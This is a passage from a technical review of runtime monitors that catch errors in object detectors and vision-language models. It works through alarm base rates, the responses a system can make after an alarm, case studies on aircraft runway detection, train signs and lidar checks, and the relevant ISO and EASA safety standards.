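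Performance also drops here when the training data differs from the test data. CADMP's AUROC for LLaVA on a set of yes-or-no questions about objects was 0.81 after training on similar questions and 0.75 after training on PASCAL VOC.

The output score is a weak signal in vision-language models, but this doesn't carry over to detectors, whose confidence score is hard to beat. A word's probability also depends on what else the model could have written. If a picture contains a cup, a spoon and a chair, each may have a probability of only 0.3 of coming next. Word position also has no counterpart in the detectors described here, since they don't write their boxes one after another.

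All these results come from fairly small open models, because outsiders can't read the internal values of the strongest commercial ones. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this problem by feeding the finished caption through a second, open model and reading that model's middle layer. This allows monitoring without access to the first model, but if the second model makes the same error about the picture, its internal values may also indicate that the invented object is there.

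## What does an alarm do for the safety of the whole system?

Suppose a detector reports 10,000 boxes and 500 of them are false. A monitor that catches 80% of the false boxes and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones raises 400 justified alarms and 475 false alarms. Both rates sound good, but over half of the alarms are wrong because there are 19 times as many correct boxes as false ones.

If $\pi$ is the share of boxes that are false, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of correct boxes that it flags, the share of alarms that are justified is:

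$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Here is how that share changes with the three rates:

| False boxes in 10,000 | False boxes caught | Correct boxes flagged | Justified alarms | False alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80% | 5% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 500 | 80% | 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 500 | 95% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 500 | 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
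| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

Flagging fewer correct boxes makes alarms much more reliable, but catching more errors barely helps. Alarms become less reliable as the detector improves, because there are fewer errors left to find. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

The simplest response to an alarm is to delete the box. In the first example, this would leave 9,025 correct boxes and 100 false ones, raising the share of correct boxes from 95% to 98.9%. But the system would also lose 475 real objects to remove 400 false detections, which is worthwhile only if a false detection does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a lost object. In a car, a lost object usually does more harm, because the car may run over a pedestrian it has lost, while a false pedestrian may only cause needless braking.

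Even a justified alarm can do harm if the system deletes the box. When a detector reports a pedestrian as a vehicle, the detection is false but the box still contains a person, and deleting the box removes the only sign that something is in the road.

### What a system can do instead

Most research on monitors doesn't cover what happens after the alarm. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) also reviews what a system can do next. It suggests that if the detector can't distinguish between "car" and "truck", the system could report "vehicle". A self-driving car would then still avoid the object without knowing its exact class.

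Another option is to wait for the next frame. If a monitor with the rates above needed three alarms in a row, and the frames were independent, it would flag only 0.0125% of correct boxes instead of 5%, but it would also catch only 51% of false ones instead of 80%. Real frames are far from independent, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian usually still does 50 milliseconds later, so both rates would change less than this. The car also keeps moving during the wait. At 50 km/h, it travels 0.7 metres between two frames of a camera that takes 20 per second.

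The system can also consult a backup sensor or look at the doubtful area again at a higher resolution. If fog or noise caused the problem, software can try to clean the image before the detector runs again. Ferreira and colleagues point out that cleaning works only for some causes. It won't help a detector name an animal that isn't on its list of classes.

For other kinds of software, engineers sometimes add a simple, well-tested controller that takes over when the complex one malfunctions. This is hard for vision, because even a simple controller needs the locations of obstacles. Cars therefore tend to fall back on emergency braking or on the human driver. Ferreira and colleagues note that it may be dangerous to brake hard on a motorway or to hand control to the driver when there is little time to react.

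Some errors need no response because they don't affect how the car drives, as may be the case when a tree is reported as a street lamp. An error about a distant obstacle also matters less at low speed. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, argue that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe, not a neural network by itself. They want engineers to list each dangerous fault separately, so that "pedestrian mistaken for a car" and "car mistaken for a pedestrian" are two entries. Each entry then needs a way to detect the fault, a planned reaction, and a measurement of how many such faults the monitor finds. Safety engineers call this measurement the diagnostic coverage, and a pooled AUROC doesn't provide it.

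The most direct test is to run the same drives with and without the monitor and count the dangerous situations it prevents. Ferreira and colleagues describe a study that did this in simulation. They also cite a finding that tests on stored data give overly optimistic results, because some safety violations showed up only in simulation.

### Three measures and a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues use three measures that put the benefit and the cost of a monitor on the same scale. Each is a share of all images:

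- **Safety gain:** the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. The monitor in the opening example has a per-box safety gain of 0.04, residual hazard of 0.01 and availability cost of 0.0475. The measures treat all errors as equally serious, so they don't show how much harm a monitor prevents.

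Dario and colleagues applied them to a small YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An image counted as wrong if it contained a false detection or a missed runway, and a detection needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to count as correct. Each of the 2,212 computer-generated test images showed one of 79 runways that the detector had never seen.

The study compared three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach, and doesn't use the image. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third, the internal monitor, reads the layer just before the detector's output and compares its values with intervals built from correct detections in the training data, much as BAM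 does.

The last column isn't in the study but follows from its figures:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | |
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Position and internal values | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
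| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The detector was wrong on about 20% of the images, so about 20% of random rejections would be correct. The checks of flight position and image properties did hardly better than that. The internal monitor was clearly better. It improved safety by a similar amount to those checks and reduced availability less than half as much, but it still rejected only a fifth of the images the detector got wrong.

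Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they achieve almost the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three monitors that rejected images at random, as often as these did, would together reach a safety gain of about 0.086, not far below 0.097.

The internal monitor's gain may be low partly because it can only examine boxes that the detector reports. The detector's precision and recall imply about 260 false detections and 480 missed runways. The second number is slightly higher than the reported error rate allows, so the published figures don't fully agree. When the detector reports nothing in an image, the monitor has no box to examine, so it could catch errors in at most about 12% of the images.

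The researchers then disturbed the test images in 15 ways. Five of them show the range of results:

| Disturbance | Images with an error | Image properties: gain, cost | Internal values: gain, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild defocus | 0.246 | 0.073, 0.267 | 0.055, 0.082 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060, 0.134 | 0.062, 0.108 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281, 0.666 | 0.080, 0.090 |
| Strong brightness change | 0.605 | 0.605, 0.395 | 0.204, 0.098 |
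| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816, 0.184 | 0.047, 0.085 |

With strong noise or a strong change in brightness, the monitor of image properties rejected every image, which is reasonable when the detector is wrong on 82% of them. The internal monitor did worse than chance on noise. It rejected 13% of the images, and only 36% of those contained an error. This is probably again due to missing boxes, since noise often stops a detector from finding anything, and the images that still have a box are the ones the detector handles best.

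Dario and colleagues therefore recommend checking the image first and using the internal monitor only on images that look normal. They also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Together, the three monitors rejected 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly.

### Errors or unfamiliar images?

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should spot unfamiliar input or the detector's errors. In strong fog, the monitor of image properties rejected 95% of the images, which is an excellent result for spotting unfamiliar input. But the detector had found the runway correctly in 70% of the rejected images, so most of the rejections were false alarms if the goal is to catch errors.

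Guérin and several colleagues argue that alarms should be judged only on how well they detect errors, because unfamiliar input is a rough proxy for errors. In the survey with Ferreira, they add that it is unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. A pedestrian in a winter coat is new to a detector trained on summer images, but few people would call this a new kind of object. To judge alarms by errors, researchers could keep their existing test images and label each one by whether the detector was right.

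Aravantinos and Schlicht reached a similar view from safety engineering. Engineers can count how many faults an alarm threshold catches and misses, but they can't check whether an uncertainty estimate is accurate, because nobody knows the "true" uncertainty of a prediction.

There is still a case for rejecting unfamiliar images. Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, describe it as a precaution and accept many false alarms in fog or noise because such images are rare. The detector was right on about 71% of the images with strong fog, but developers who had never tested it in fog would have little reason to rely on it there. Engineers can also keep the same image check when they retrain the detector, whereas they have to rebuild and retest a monitor of its internal values.

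These arguments support having a check for unfamiliar images, but not treating its success at spotting them as evidence that it catches errors. Many of the results for SAFE, VOS and BAM are easy to misread in this way. Ferreira and colleagues add that a monitor may catch errors caused by noise but miss those caused by new objects, so tests should still cover each cause separately.

### Checks from outside the network

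A monitor can check detections without using the network's values. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) used simple geometry to check detections of three German shunting signs. One sign means stop, and the other two allow the train to pass. Each sign shows two similar shapes, roughly half-circles, and the signs differ mainly in whether the gap between the shapes is horizontal, diagonal or vertical.

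For each box, their monitor cuts out the image and looks for two outlines that don't overlap and have similar areas and directions. It accepts the box only if their direction is within 18 degrees of the angle expected for the reported sign. The test used 28,283 generated images with 43,638 signs and three sizes of YOLOv8:

| Detector | Correct, before | False, before | Correct, after | False, after |
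|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25,514 | 4,597 | 21,714 | 2 |
| Small | 26,790 | 3,545 | 22,831 | 3 |
| Medium | 22,728 | 5,944 | 20,460 | 0 |

No internal monitor described so far comes close to removing 4,595 of 4,597 false detections. The check should also catch most confusions between the three signs, because each has a different angle. The evidence that internal signals can detect errors is weakest for class confusion.

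The check still rejected 3,800 of the nano model's correct detections (15%), and these made up 45% of its alarms. How much this matters depends on the sign. Losing a correct stop sign could cause an accident, whereas losing a correct "pass" sign only causes a delay, provided the train waits whenever it detects no permission to pass. Roßbach and Leuschel give only combined numbers for the three signs, and they rely on other safety measures for signs that the system misses.

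The test was also fairly easy for a geometric rule. Roßbach and Leuschel made the images by distorting a few pictures of the signs and pasting them onto photographs of railway tracks, whereas real signs may be dirty, bent or partly hidden. The method also needs an object that a person can describe with a rule, and nobody has a comparable rule for pedestrians.

A second sensor can check a wider range of objects. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) used lidar to check the PointPillars detector. The monitor follows the lidar points outwards from the car and treats a slope of up to 5 degrees as road. Points that are clearly above the road, but too low to drive under, always count as obstacles. Two neural networks help classify the doubtful cases, but they can't change the result for the clear ones. The monitor then compares the detector's boxes with a map of the occupied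 areas and corrects the list of objects.

The test covered 3,046 objects on the road, up to 36 metres ahead. An object counted as found if a box or an occupied area touched it at all:

| Detector's confidence threshold | Missed objects, before and after | False detections, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 → 4 | 224 → 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 → 4 | 115 → 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 → 4 | 45 → 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 → 4 | 9 → 62 |
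| 0.8 | 542 → 4 | 0 → 58 |

The monitor left only four objects undetected at every threshold, all largely hidden behind another vehicle. But it reduced false detections only at the lowest threshold. At the others it added more than it removed, because it flagged low branches, roadside plants and spray from wet roads as obstacles. Buerkle and colleagues warn that such errors can lead to frequent unwanted braking of the kind Tesla and Honda drivers complained about.

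Lidar can show that something is in the road, but this monitor doesn't check what it is, so a truck reported as a car would pass the check. Ferreira and colleagues say that extra sensors in general work well for checking geometry but poorly for checking class. The detector, PointPillars, also uses lidar, so a sensor fault could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor at once.

Outside checks have an advantage over internal signals when the network reports an object in empty space (a background error), or when a simple rule can describe the object. Internal signals don't need a second sensor or a rule, but they come from the same computation that produced the error.

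### What standards and regulators ask for

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers the risk that a system works as designed but not well enough, if the system depends on sensors and algorithms to understand its surroundings. It applies when an undamaged detector reports a shadow as a pedestrian.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. According to the introduction to its August 2024 draft, the field is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements. Manufacturers instead have to build a safety argument for each project and support it with evidence. The guidance covers AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a neural network that monitors a detector's activations would need a safety argument too.

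The published version has a chapter on measures during operation, including technical safety measures and collecting data from vehicles in use. An annex to the draft also lists out-of-distribution data, monitoring several scores, and interpretable internal features, but the annex sets no requirements. ISO states that the document doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A manufacturer could use internal signals as part of its evidence, but would have to show that they work in its own vehicle.

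Aviation rules for machine learning are still in development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024, which it described as neither definitive nor detailed. It proposed formal specifications in November 2025 and a new version of the guidance in June 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The evidence it lists includes testing, robustness checks and performance monitoring, but not activations. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. This warning applies to any monitor whose only response is to hand control to a human.

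According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, current certification guidance calls for monitoring the operating conditions and comparing them with the training data. Neither check needs access to the network's internal values. Both closely resemble the landing study's checks of flight position and image properties, which were hardly better than random rejection at finding errors on undisturbed images.
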